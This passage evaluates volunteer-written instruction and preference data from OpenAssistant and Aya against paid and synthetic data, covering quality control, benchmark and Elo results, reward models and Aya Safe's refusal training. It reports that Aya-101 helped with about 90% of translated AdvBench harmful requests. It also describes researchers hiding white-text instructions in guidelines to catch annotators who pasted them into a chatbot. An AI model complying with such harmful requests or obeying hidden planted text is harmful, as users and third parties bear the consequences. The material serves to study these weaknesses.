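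Aya also told volunteers not to submit model-written text. Volunteers were probably less tempted to use ChatGPT in languages it handled badly, and native speakers would have spotted its mistakes more easily. But Aya was collecting data in the same months as these studies, so an increase in pasted model-written text is another possible explanation for the longer replies that followed the Aya Score.

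Chatbots have become much better and more widely used since the summer of 2023, so the rate of chatbot use on an unsupervised writing task is probably higher now. Paying a professional service doesn't solve this. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers hired annotators through an annotation service to compare AI-written research plans, and caught one using a language model during the pilot. They told the service to enforce a strict ban. They also hid instructions in the guidelines in white text, which a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would receive if someone pasted in the whole document. Like OpenAssistant's phrase search, this only catches people who don't hide their chatbot use.

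### Quality control in paid projects

*Llama 2* (2023) describes the most direct form of control. A team of content managers read the annotations Meta had collected and approved the ones it would use for training. Under the written standard, a reply only had to fit the conversation, follow the prompt's instructions, and avoid writing errors and harmful content. Unlike Meta's, Aya's written criteria required the answer to be correct.

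Meta's project and Aya differed more in what happened after the review. Meta's managers could fix small problems, and anything they didn't approve stayed out of the training data. Aya included original pairs in its dataset even if reviewers rejected them. This difference has little to do with pay, because Aya had already collected the votes and could have published them or left out the pairs that several people had rejected.

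Supervision is harder to copy without a regular workforce. *AEGIS* (2024), a project on moderating unsafe content, had three annotators label each text. Two or three times a week, project leads checked the labels, re-examining at least 15% of the texts overall, and sent each annotator corrections with a short explanation. Annotators had to attend group training every two weeks and had at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels.

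OpenAssistant did more checking per item, with three volunteers reviewing every message. But a volunteer who knew the guidelines well probably learned little from two strangers' votes, and one who had misunderstood them might never find out. Aya's reviewers could explain a low rating in a text box, which is closer to what the leads of AEGIS did, although the reviewer might have misunderstood the guidelines too. Few volunteers would have accepted compulsory training every fortnight, given that Aya's were active on only five days on average.

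Attention checks, which are planted questions with a known answer, are a cheaper way to catch people who click without reading. *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of artificial conversations about violence against women and girls, paid annotators £8 an hour and explained the checks to them in advance. A volunteer project could also use attention checks. It would lose some goodwill, but it could ignore the votes of people who failed, with no dispute over pay.

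Paid projects can also have many people judge the same item. In Community Alignment, Meta's preference dataset, Zhang and colleagues had at least ten annotators judge each of more than 2,500 sets of replies. With that much overlap, a researcher can see whether one annotator disagrees with everyone else or the question divides people. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the annotations. An explanation takes effort to write, so it is some evidence that the annotator read the replies, though a chatbot could write one in seconds.

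In Cohere's account of the professionals who corrected Aya's test prompts, Singh and colleagues base their confidence in the work partly on two less measurable factors: the trust they built with the annotators and how much the annotators cared about the outcome. Organisers of a volunteer project could cite the same factors.

OpenAssistant surveyed its volunteers on Discord about the quality of the data. About 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, 30% were neutral and 11% disagreed. They were describing messages that had not yet been fully moderated, so the released data should be somewhat better. But the survey mostly reached people who liked the project enough to stay, and even in this group about 41% did not agree.

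None of these figures is directly comparable to the 73% agreement between OpenAI's contractors. OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings before releasing them, so the data doesn't show how often they disagreed. The release does give averages for the yes-or-no labels. If three people reviewed a message and the average for "hate speech" is 0.33, one said yes and two said no. A researcher could use these averages to work out how consistently volunteers applied the rules, but not how consistently they judged which of two acceptable replies was better.

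## Models trained on volunteer-written instructions

Another way to judge volunteers' replies is to train a model on them, since a model that learns from bad replies should write bad ones. Both projects trained such models, and outside researchers trained more on OpenAssistant's data. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are long obsolete, but comparing them still helps in judging the data. Volunteer data improved open-ended answers more than scores on standard tests, and it did little to make models refuse harmful requests.

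### OpenAssistant's own models

Köpf and colleagues trained each model on whole branches of conversation trees, one at a time, with markers showing who had written each message. They trained it to predict only the assistant's replies, then averaged its scores on seven standard tests. One has yes-or-no questions about a passage, another requires identifying the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and several use school science questions.

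| Model | Before fine-tuning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 60.33 | 60.28 | −0.05 |
| Falcon 40B, volunteers' best replies only | 72.29 | 74.04 | +1.75 |
| Falcon 40B, volunteers' replies and other data | 72.29 | 74.40 | +2.11 |
| LLaMA 30B | not given | 68.03 | unknown |

Köpf and colleagues write that models using OpenAssistant's data consistently outperformed the models they started from. The Pythia model is an exception. Its score fell by 0.05, which is surely noise but isn't a gain. For LLaMA, they compared the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model, which scored 68.03, with the untuned 65-billion-parameter model, which scored 67.24. Without the smaller model's starting score, we can't tell how much of its final score came from fine-tuning.

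Pythia is also a poor test of volunteer data because it was trained on a lot of other material. For these experiments, OpenAssistant first trained Pythia on other instruction datasets, including GPT4All, GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts, and collections of jokes and poems. It then trained the model on a mix of the volunteers' conversations, data written by Databricks employees, and replies from language models.

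Falcon's 74.04 is the only score in the table from a model fine-tuned solely on volunteers' writing. According to OpenAssistant's *Open-Assistant Falcon 40B SFT OASST-TOP1 Model*, developers trained it on only the top-ranked replies, going through them about seven and a half times. The result depends on the volunteers who ranked replies as well as those who wrote them. A second Falcon trained on randomly chosen replies would have shown how much the ranking helped, but Köpf and colleagues don't report one.

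A gain of 1.75 points is modest, but there was little reason to expect more, because these tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense that a model picks up in pretraining. Training on a few tens of thousands of conversations can change how a model answers much more easily than it can add knowledge.

Köpf and colleagues also gave one of their models some political questionnaires that another researcher had used on ChatGPT. Its answers were more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's. The team calls this result very preliminary, but it is mildly reassuring for anyone who expected a strong political slant because the volunteers were mostly young men.

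### The comparison with ChatGPT

The OpenAssistant result that got the most attention in April 2023 was a comparison of its 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAssistant's draft paper reported a preference rate of 48.3% for the Pythia model and 51.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that volunteers made the comparisons.

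*OpenAssistant*, an article from the German technology publisher Heise, gives two reasons to discount the model's near tie with ChatGPT. OpenAssistant did unusually well on a few prompts, and without them its share falls to about 40%. It also refused fewer requests than ChatGPT, so it probably won some comparisons just by answering. Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher who founded fast.ai, was among those who criticised OpenAssistant's claim to have the first fully open chat model that could compete with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Heise agreed that the claim was probably a little exaggerated.

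The volunteers likely came from OpenAssistant's own community. If so, some of them had spent weeks writing the kind of reply they were judging, and they could have preferred that style even without knowing which model had produced a reply.

The abstract of the version that Köpf and colleagues presented at NeurIPS that year cites the improvements on standard benchmarks and doesn't mention the contest. In the paper, a language model judges the replies, and Köpf and colleagues convert its judgments into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

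| Model | Elo rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B, volunteers' best replies only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, volunteers' replies and other data | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Pythia 12B | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA 30B | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Pythia's rating implies that it would beat ChatGPT about 34% of the time. The comparison used a later version and a different judge than the original contest did, but 34% is much closer to Heise's 40% than to 48.3%.

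The Falcon model trained only on volunteers' replies has a higher Elo rating than ChatGPT, which implies that it would win about 62% of their comparisons. But it solved only 9% of the programming problems in HumanEval, while ChatGPT solved 72%, and it was also far behind on OpenAI Evals, a broad set of tests that OpenAI released with GPT-4. A judge who reads answers to everyday prompts can easily prefer a fluent model that programs poorly. Volunteer data seems to have been good for producing that fluency. Köpf and colleagues report anecdotally that users found their models less robotic than commercial ones.

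### The same model with different data

The two Falcon models allow a fairer comparison because they started from the same pretrained model. Köpf and colleagues trained the mixed version on the volunteers' conversations combined with five other datasets.

| Source | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant volunteers | 29,899 | 34% |
| Vicuna (people's prompts, a language model's replies) | 16,963 | 19% |
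| Databricks employees | 14,250 | 16% |
| Code Alpaca (programming tasks, written by a language model) | 9,510 | 11% |
| Questions based on Wikipedia | 9,434 | 11% |
| School maths problems | 8,351 | 9% |

Adding employee-written and synthetic data raised the score on OpenAI Evals from 0.26 to 0.44 and helped slightly with programming. It also lowered the Elo rating by 139 points, so the judge would prefer the volunteers-only model about 69% of the time. The rating may have fallen because short factual answers and worked arithmetic problems in the added data made the mixed model's replies shorter. Another possible reason is that the volunteers-only model was trained on only the best reply to each prompt, while the mixed model's training data could include the top two. Because several things changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which of the added datasets helped or hurt.

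The mixed version included volunteers' conversations only in 20 European languages, so it left out those in Japanese, Arabic, Basque and Bengali.

In the first study of the Tülu models, in 2023, Yizhong Wang, Hamish Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the same LLaMA model on a dozen datasets and tested each copy on knowledge, reasoning, maths, programming and open-ended answers. No dataset gave the best results on every test. GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers and rated the model trained on OpenAssistant's data far above those trained on Databricks' employee-written data or the original Alpaca data. It rated models trained on newer synthetic data higher still, whether that data consisted of GPT-4's replies or of conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. Training on the volunteers' data made little difference to factual knowledge.

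Models trained on the volunteers' data therefore did better than models trained on data from Databricks employees or an early language model, but within a few weeks of OASST1's release they were doing worse than models trained on the best synthetic data. The advantage over the Databricks data is not surprising, since the employees had brief guidelines and no one ranked their answers. OpenAssistant's reviews and rankings may have contributed as much as its writers did.

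Tim Dettmers and colleagues found a similar split that year while testing QLoRA, a way of fine-tuning large models with little memory. A small selection of OpenAssistant's best-ranked conversations made a better chatbot than a much larger sample of FLAN v2, which consists mostly of academic tasks turned into instructions with templates. But models trained on FLAN v2 scored higher on a test of academic knowledge. The team called the models trained on OpenAssistant's data Guanaco.

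Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Elo ratings for Guanaco and other models on its page *Response Generation on Open Assistant 953 prompts (test)*, with GPT-4 as the judge. The largest Guanaco, with 65 billion parameters, scored 1,008, almost level with ChatGPT at 1,015. GPT-4 scored 1,294. At 13 billion parameters, Guanaco scored 885 and Vicuna 936. Both are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, so comparing them is close to directly comparing volunteers' replies with ChatGPT's as training data. ChatGPT's replies produced the better model, but the gap is small, and Vicuna would be expected to win only about 57% of the time.

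The prompts came from OpenAssistant, which should have helped Guanaco, but the use of GPT-4 as the judge may have helped Vicuna. GPT-4 tends to rate long, tidy answers higher, and its own style is probably closer to ChatGPT's than to a volunteer's. This bias alone could plausibly explain a difference of 51 points, so the difference isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote better replies than the volunteers did. It doesn't support the opposite view either, and the synthetic replies took far less effort to produce.

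### How Aya-101 used the volunteers' pairs

Cohere For AI released a model, Aya-101, alongside the volunteers' data. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024, *Aya Model*) made it by fine-tuning mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2019. They knew that mT5 was old and fairly weak, but chose it because it covered 101 languages and no newer open model covered nearly as many.

The Aya team trained Aya-101 on 203 million examples, of which the volunteers' pairs made up only 199,500, or about 0.1%. The team left out the Wolof pairs because mT5 had not been trained on that language. Most of the other examples came from xP3x, a larger version of the older multilingual dataset xP3. The team also used templates, machine translations and a set of 6.8 million synthetic pairs. For the synthetic pairs, it had Cohere's commercial model Command answer about 62,000 English prompts that people had written for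 ChatGPT, then translated the prompts and answers into 93 languages. The training data also included a cleaned version of OpenAssistant's conversations, so Aya-101 was trained on work by both projects' volunteers.

If Üstün and colleagues had sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, only about 25,000 of the 25 million training samples would have been volunteer-written pairs. They instead tried three mixes, all of which gave the volunteers' pairs much more weight.

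| Source | Volunteer-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' pairs | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Templates from the Aya Collection | 4% | 10% | 1.5% |
| xP3x | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Other public datasets | 6% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Machine translations | 30% | 20% | 47.5% |
| Translated replies from Command | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Average times the model saw each volunteer pair | 31 | 25 | 13 |

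The results table includes mT0x, which Üstün and colleagues made by training the same mT5 model on xP3x alone. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | mT0x | Volunteer-heavy | Template-heavy | Translation-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 71.7 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 76.7 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 45.9 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 85.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
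| XWinograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 60.6 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 70.7 |
| Translation into English | 20.2 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| Translation from English | 14.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Summarisation | 21.4 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Question answering | 76.1 | 77.9 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

Üstün and colleagues write that the volunteer-heavy mix commonly had the lowest average performance. The averages support this only narrowly. On the first four tests, it ties with the translation-heavy mix at 73.9, and on the other four it trails mainly because the translation-heavy mix is four points better at translating into English. On individual tests, it came last in three of the eight, by 0.7 points or less each time, and first in one.

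All three mixes beat mT0x on every test, and the choice of mix mattered much less than model size. On the first four tests, the average score rose from 45.9 for a 1.2-billion-parameter version to 73.9 for the full 13-billion-parameter model. The best and worst mixes differed by 1.2 points.

### Whether repetition was to blame

Üstün and colleagues blame the small size of the volunteer dataset rather than its quality. They say that at a weight of 25%, the model saw each pair more than 30 times, which may have led it to memorise the examples instead of learning from them. Their count is correct, since a quarter of the 25 million training samples is 6.25 million, or about 31 for each of the 199,500 pairs.

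The overfitting explanation is less convincing when applied to the template-heavy mix, which repeated each volunteer pair 25 times and scored best on five of the eight tests. Unless overfitting gets much worse between the 25th and the 31st repetition, it can't account for much of the difference between these two mixes.

More likely, giving the volunteers' data more weight left less room for data that resembled the tests. The template-heavy mix took 30% of its samples from xP3x, which contains the training portions of the summarisation and question-answering tests. The translation-heavy mix contained more non-English text, which Üstün and colleagues suggest helped the resulting model translate. Volunteer-written text, such as a Malay speaker's description of nasi lemak, would have helped little with any of these tests.

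The first four tests are an especially odd way to judge the volunteers' work because the model doesn't write anything in them. Researchers present the possible answers and check which one the model gives the highest probability. The volunteers' replies averaged 501 characters, more than twice as long as those in the Aya Collection's templates, and surely served mainly to help the model write full answers.

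Üstün and colleagues compared mixes on open-ended answers, using 250 prompts from Aya's volunteers in each of five languages and GPT-4 as the judge. The translation-heavy model won 47% of the comparisons, the template-heavy model won 31%, and the rest were ties. Based on this result, they chose the translation-heavy mix for the finished Aya-101. But they didn't test the volunteer-heavy model this way, although it had a better chance of winning this comparison than any other.

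Another of their experiments is more favourable to the volunteers' data. Starting with xP3x, they trained further models with templates added, then translations, then the volunteers' pairs. The templates accounted for most of the improvement on the multiple-choice tests, and the translations for most of the improvement in translation. Open-ended answers improved with every addition, including the volunteers' pairs, which came last. This suggests that the volunteers supplied something the templates and translations had not. However, GPT-4 was again the judge, and testing one order of addition can't show how useful each source would be alone.

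A clearer experiment would have varied only the weight of the volunteers' data and kept everything else in the same relative proportions. At 2%, the model would have seen each volunteer-written pair two or three times, so overfitting would hardly have been a concern. Comparing open-ended answers from models trained at 2%, 10% and 25% would have shown whether the volunteers' data was worth repeating.

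### How people judged the finished model

Cohere paid professional annotators to compare Aya-101's answers with those of its rivals in seven languages. On average, the annotators preferred Aya-101 to mT0x 77% of the time. Both models came from mT5, so the difference shows how much the training data mattered. But volunteers wrote only a tenth of the new data, so the result is evidence for the mix as a whole.

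The prompts were versions of ones that Databricks' employees had written, and Aya-101 probably benefited from having trained on translations of many similar ones. Still, the result shows that human preferences and standard test scores can differ sharply. The original mT0, which covers fewer languages, averaged 72.9 on the four multiple-choice tests, only one point less than Aya-101. But its answers averaged 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya-101, and annotators mostly preferred the longer ones because they at least addressed the prompt.

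These human judgements were about as reliable as those of OpenAI's contractors. Two annotators judging the same answers agreed between 65% and 77% of the time. GPT-4's judgements matched theirs at about the same rate, but only 3% of its judgements were ties, compared with 15% of the annotators'. Annotators often chose a tie because both answers were bad.

The annotators also found many faults in Aya-101. It repeated itself, drifted off topic and got facts wrong, and its grammar was poor in Russian and Serbian. Üstün and colleagues suspect that errors in the translated training data caused many of these faults, since a translation program repeats the same kinds of mistakes in a given language. Translations and translated synthetic data made up 70% of the final training mix.

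### Native writing against translation

If translation errors did this much damage, replacing some translations with volunteers' own writing should have helped. This is the strongest practical argument for Aya, but Aya's experiments don't test it well.

Üstün and colleagues compared Aya-101 with Bactrian-X, a version of LLaMA trained on machine translations of the Alpaca and Databricks instruction datasets. GPT-4 judged the two models' answers to prompts written by Aya volunteers. Bactrian-X won 60% of the comparisons in English, while Aya-101 won an average of 82% across Chinese, Turkish, Telugu and Arabic. But LLaMA was pretrained mostly on English text and mT5, Aya-101's base model, on 101 languages, which could explain this pattern regardless of the instruction data. Aya-101's instruction data was also mostly translated.

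Pinzhen Chen, Simon Yu and colleagues ran a better experiment in 2024. They fine-tuned the same models separately on instructions written by native speakers and on instructions translated from English, then tested both versions on native and translated material. The models trained on native instructions did noticeably better on tests originally written in the language and on tests that required them to write an answer, especially when the models were strong. The difference mostly did not show up on other kinds of tests.

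Native data could be better because it is free of translation errors or because it covers things that English speakers don't write about. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues translated native instructions into another language and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the local subject matter. They compared the result with ordinary translations from English and found that the local knowledge was itself valuable. A Persian question about the pigeon tower at Meybod would still be useful after being clumsily translated into English and back, because no English dataset is likely to contain it.

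This casts doubt on the scores from Aya's weighting experiment. XNLI, XCOPA and XStoryCloze are translations of English tests in which the model chooses between given answers. According to Chen and colleagues, such tests are the least likely to show any benefit from native writing. The volunteers' data may have helped Aya-101 in ways that most of its evaluation couldn't detect.

It also means that native data probably became more valuable as models improved on mT5, which was already weak by the standards of 2024. A model that can barely form a sentence in Telugu gains little from a subtle question about Telugu poetry, but a stronger model can learn from it.

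### The shortage of refusals

Neither project aimed to collect many harmful requests paired with good refusals, and OpenAssistant told prompters not to write requests that an assistant could only refuse. Köpf and colleagues say that their models closely followed the project's guidelines, but they give no figures. They also warn that the models may behave unsafely and are probably vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads.

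Üstün and colleagues measured how often Aya-101 helps with harmful requests. They gave it 120 such requests in each language, from a translated version of AdvBench, and had people read the replies in English, Arabic and Hindi. A reply counted as harmful if it took the request seriously and gave the user something to act on. Aya-101 gave harmful replies to 89–90% of the requests.

GPT-4 judged a wider range of languages and found lower rates of harmful responses in some of them, including 65% in Zulu. The Zulu rate was lower because Aya-101 wrote Zulu less well, which made its instructions less likely to be usable, not because it was more cautious.

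Aya-101 refused far more requests when each was preceded by a simple instruction to decide whether the request was harmful and, if so, to explain that it doesn't help with such things. With this instruction, translated into each language, it refused 88% of the requests on average. Many of the refusals identified the model as a language model trained by Cohere. Üstün and colleagues concluded that it had learned to refuse from the synthetic replies written by Command, so what ability it had to refuse came mainly from a company's model rather than from the volunteers.

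Leaving the instruction in place all the time would have caused other problems. Such instructions make models refuse harmless requests too, and in some tests this one made toxic text about racial and gender groups more likely. Üstün and colleagues therefore used it only to create training data:

1. They collected 1,360 harmful requests per language from two public datasets, using machine translation for languages the datasets didn't cover.
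2. They put the safety instruction in front of each request and had an early version of Aya-101, acting as the teacher, write a reply.
3. They removed the instruction and paired each reply with the original request.
4. They trained a new model, Aya Safe, on the usual mix with these pairs added at a weight of 3%.

People judged 4–11% of Aya Safe's replies harmful in the three languages. Üstün and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 78–89%. That range looks more like a difference in percentage points, because a drop from about 90% to 4–11% is a relative reduction of roughly 88–96%. Across all the languages tested, an average of 5% of Aya Safe's replies were harmful, compared with 12% for its teacher with the safety instruction.

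Aya Safe performed only slightly worse than the original model. Its scores on the standard tests were 0.2 to 3.2 points lower. When annotators compared ordinary answers, they preferred the original model 36% of the time and Aya Safe 28%, and called the rest ties. Üstün and colleagues checked the English and Turkish answers for needless refusals and found one, to a harmless request for financial advice. However, annotators complained that Aya Safe's refusals were repetitive and too apologetic.

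Many of the requests used to train Aya Safe came from the same collection as the test requests and were very similar to them. Aya Safe's success on the test shows that it learned to refuse that type of request. Üstün and colleagues didn't test it against skilled attempts to get round its refusals, which they considered outside the scope of their work.

Refusals written by volunteers would probably have been more varied and better suited to each request than those generated by a model. But writing 1,360 in each of Aya's 65 languages would have meant 88,400 refusals, equal to 43% of the number of pairs in the whole Aya Dataset. Volunteers, including teachers and students, would also have had to read requests for help with violence and fraud. Using a model spared them that work and covered languages in which Aya had only one or two active volunteers.

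## Reward models trained on volunteer rankings and votes

OpenAssistant trained reward models on its volunteers' rankings, while Aya had no rankings to train on. In one comparison, a reward model trained on OpenAssistant's data scored higher than models trained on two paid datasets and lower than a model trained on a third. Reward models trained on unpaid votes cast on Reddit or while using a chatbot have had more mixed results.

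### How a comparison becomes a score

Köpf and colleagues trained their reward models with the same loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. For a single comparison, it is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here x is the prompt along with any earlier messages, w is the reply that won the comparison, and l is the reply that lost. The reward model gives the replies the scores r(x, w) and r(x, l). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer w. The logarithm is natural. A prompt with K replies yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, and the loss is averaged over that prompt's comparisons, so a prompt with nine replies doesn't count 36 times as much as a prompt with two.

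Suppose the reward model scores the winning reply 1.2 and the losing reply 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that people prefer the winner is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training reduces the loss by raising the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the adjustment is larger when the model ranks the replies in the wrong order.

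Random mistakes by annotators shrink the differences between scores. If one label in four is wrong, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance for the better reply, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. With enough comparisons, the better reply still gets the higher score. Shared biases are harder to deal with, because if most annotators prefer long replies, more data only strengthens the model's bias toward them.

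### OpenAssistant's RLHF results

In 2023, Köpf and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 30B on instruction data, then trained it further with a reward model and PPO, using the same kind of drift penalty as OpenAI.

| Test | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating, with language models as judges | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Average of seven standard tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |

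The 89-point rise in Elo means the judges would prefer the RLHF model about 63% of the time. The model's expected share of wins against ChatGPT also rose, from 32% to 44%. The other scores hardly changed, except in programming, where the model solved about eight fewer HumanEval problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this drop could be due to chance.

Many users told Köpf and colleagues that the RLHF models followed instructions more closely. But the team acknowledges that it didn't get the large, consistent improvement over SFT that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT.

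They suspect that this was partly because the volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies written by a model. Two people's answers to the same question often differ in effort, spelling and formatting, and a reward model can predict many rankings from those differences alone. But during RLHF it scores replies from a single fine-tuned model. Nearly all of these are fluent and tidy, and their faults are more likely to be invented facts or missed parts of the request. The reward model may have learned too little about such faults from rankings of human-written replies.

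To test this, a project could have the same volunteers rank two human replies and two model replies to each of several thousand prompts. It would train one reward model on each set of rankings, test both on new rankings of model replies, and use each for RLHF. If the hypothesis is right, the one trained on rankings of model replies should do better on the new rankings and produce the better assistant. Köpf and colleagues planned to check this by collecting rankings of their own models' replies, but their paper has no results from that check.

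### OpenAssistant's rankings against paid data

NVIDIA compared OpenAssistant's preference data with data from paid annotators in two papers. In the earlier one, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on OpenAssistant's conversations. They then trained one copy on OpenAssistant's rankings and another on HH-RLHF, the comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant.

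They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as above, but scores a reply by how much more likely the assistant model is to write it than when training began. Training therefore makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The starting model scored 6.29, the copy trained on volunteers' rankings 6.98, and the copy trained on paid comparisons 6.94. The two trained copies effectively tied, since a difference of 0.04 on 80 questions means very little. The volunteers' dataset was less than a fifth of the size of the paid one, with 59,400 judged replies against 337,700. But the starting model had already been trained on the volunteers' conversations, which may have affected the result in either direction.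 Training with PPO on the paid data gave a higher score of 7.21, but there is no matching PPO result for the volunteers' data.

The paper also introduced HelpSteer, a dataset in which about 200 paid American contractors rated an NVIDIA model's replies for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The contractors had passed an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. Wang and colleagues trained models to write replies that matched given ratings, then prompted them with the highest ratings when using them. The model scored 6.90 on MT Bench when trained with only OpenAssistant's ratings, 7.36 with only HelpSteer's, and 7.54 with both.

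The paid ratings were more useful here, but the paid and volunteer raters had answered different questions. OpenAssistant's volunteers rated creativity and humour, and humour was barely correlated with quality (−0.10). HelpSteer's paid raters scored correctness separately, and it had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness. A volunteer project could also collect correctness ratings.

Pay probably mattered more for the choice of tasks. In earlier work with OpenAssistant's data, Wang and colleagues had seen poor results on tasks such as summarising, rewriting or extracting facts from a text. They suggest that volunteers found these tasks less appealing because the prompts were long. HelpSteer's prompts average 2,492 characters, compared with 398 in OpenAssistant's data. Volunteers can skip a task like reading a dull report and judging four summaries of it, but a company can pay someone to do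 it.

### What separated good paid data from bad

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on four datasets, starting from Llama 3 70B each time. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of replies in four categories, with one reply in each pair known to be better. The score for a category is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the better reply higher, so guessing would score about 50. The overall score is the average of the four categories.

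| Training data | Judged replies | Annotators | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 21,400 | Paid | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 59,400 | Volunteers | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 337,700 | Paid | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 37,100 | Paid | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

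The reward model trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer data came second, and the best and worst were both trained on paid data. HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 scored 22.7 points apart, although NVIDIA collected both through the same vendor, Scale AI. The gap between HelpSteer2 and OpenAssistant was only 9.7 points.

OpenAssistant's lead over HH-RLHF comes entirely from the reasoning category, which covers maths and code. Without that category, HH-RLHF would average 76.7 and OpenAssistant 75.5. OpenAssistant drew its volunteers from a community of machine-learning enthusiasts, who may have been better than most crowdworkers at judging technical answers.

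These results also bear on Köpf and colleagues' hypothesis that training on rankings of human-written replies handicapped OpenAssistant's reward model. If the handicap were serious, the model should have done worse at choosing between chatbots' replies than reward models trained on judgements of model-written replies, such as those in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. It scored a few points lower on the easy chat pairs, but on the hard ones it beat the HH-RLHF model and nearly matched the HelpSteer model. The use of human-written replies therefore probably isn't the main reason for OpenAssistant's disappointing RLHF results, though RewardBench doesn't test what happens during RLHF itself.

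HelpSteer2 used replies from stronger and more varied models than HelpSteer did. At least three people rated each reply, and 3.41 on average, compared with one for HelpSteer. Annotators also rated both replies to a prompt one after the other, which made their scores easier to compare. Around 1,000 people took part, and NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half the annotations.

HelpSteer2's paid annotators at first scored only 0.465 for agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. NVIDIA clarified the guidelines, and Scale AI removed annotators who often disagreed with others and had at least two people review each annotation. Agreement rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the examples with the largest disagreements. Part of this increase is automatic, since the team kept only the three most similar ratings of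 each reply and discarding disagreement raises agreement. But clarifying the guidelines and removing careless annotators presumably also improved the data.

OpenAssistant already had three people rank each set of replies. It could also have clarified its guidelines as it went along, or ignored rankings from people who rarely agreed with the others. Discarding half of the volunteers' work would have been harder, because they would reasonably have resented it.

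The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing several values on HelpSteer2, then reused it for the others. They also trained the HelpSteer2 model to predict ratings from 0 to 4 on five qualities, which gives it more information than just which reply won. HH-RLHF contains only comparisons, so it can't be used that way.

### What a fixed budget buys

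These tests don't account for how much each judgement cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data bought with the same amount of money. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), first with SFT on the preferred replies and then with DPO on the comparisons. The two tasks were answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts.

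They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers to attack its models. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played both user and assistant, and a larger model voted 32 times on which of two replies was better. Each synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness comparisons.

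A separate language model judged each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers. Banerjee and colleagues checked this judge against two members of their own group on 50 helpfulness comparisons. Its choices matched one person's 72% of the time and the other's 76%, and the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time.

For helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and the gains then levelled off. Olmo's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think each additional example probably added less new information because all the examples came from one small generator and one judge.

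The best human dataset was HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2, for which annotators compared replies under detailed guidelines. At budgets up to $1,000, models trained on it performed about the same as before training. At $13,000, which paid for 10,000 comparisons, they improved a great deal and beat the best result from synthetic data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

Human data did worse on summarisation, where it never matched synthetic data, even at $13,000, and small amounts made the model worse. Qwen won 41% of comparisons before any training, 20% after 230 human examples and 53% after 12,000. The researchers also spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and synthetic data, with 95–99% of the money going on human data, and almost every mixture did worse than the better source alone.

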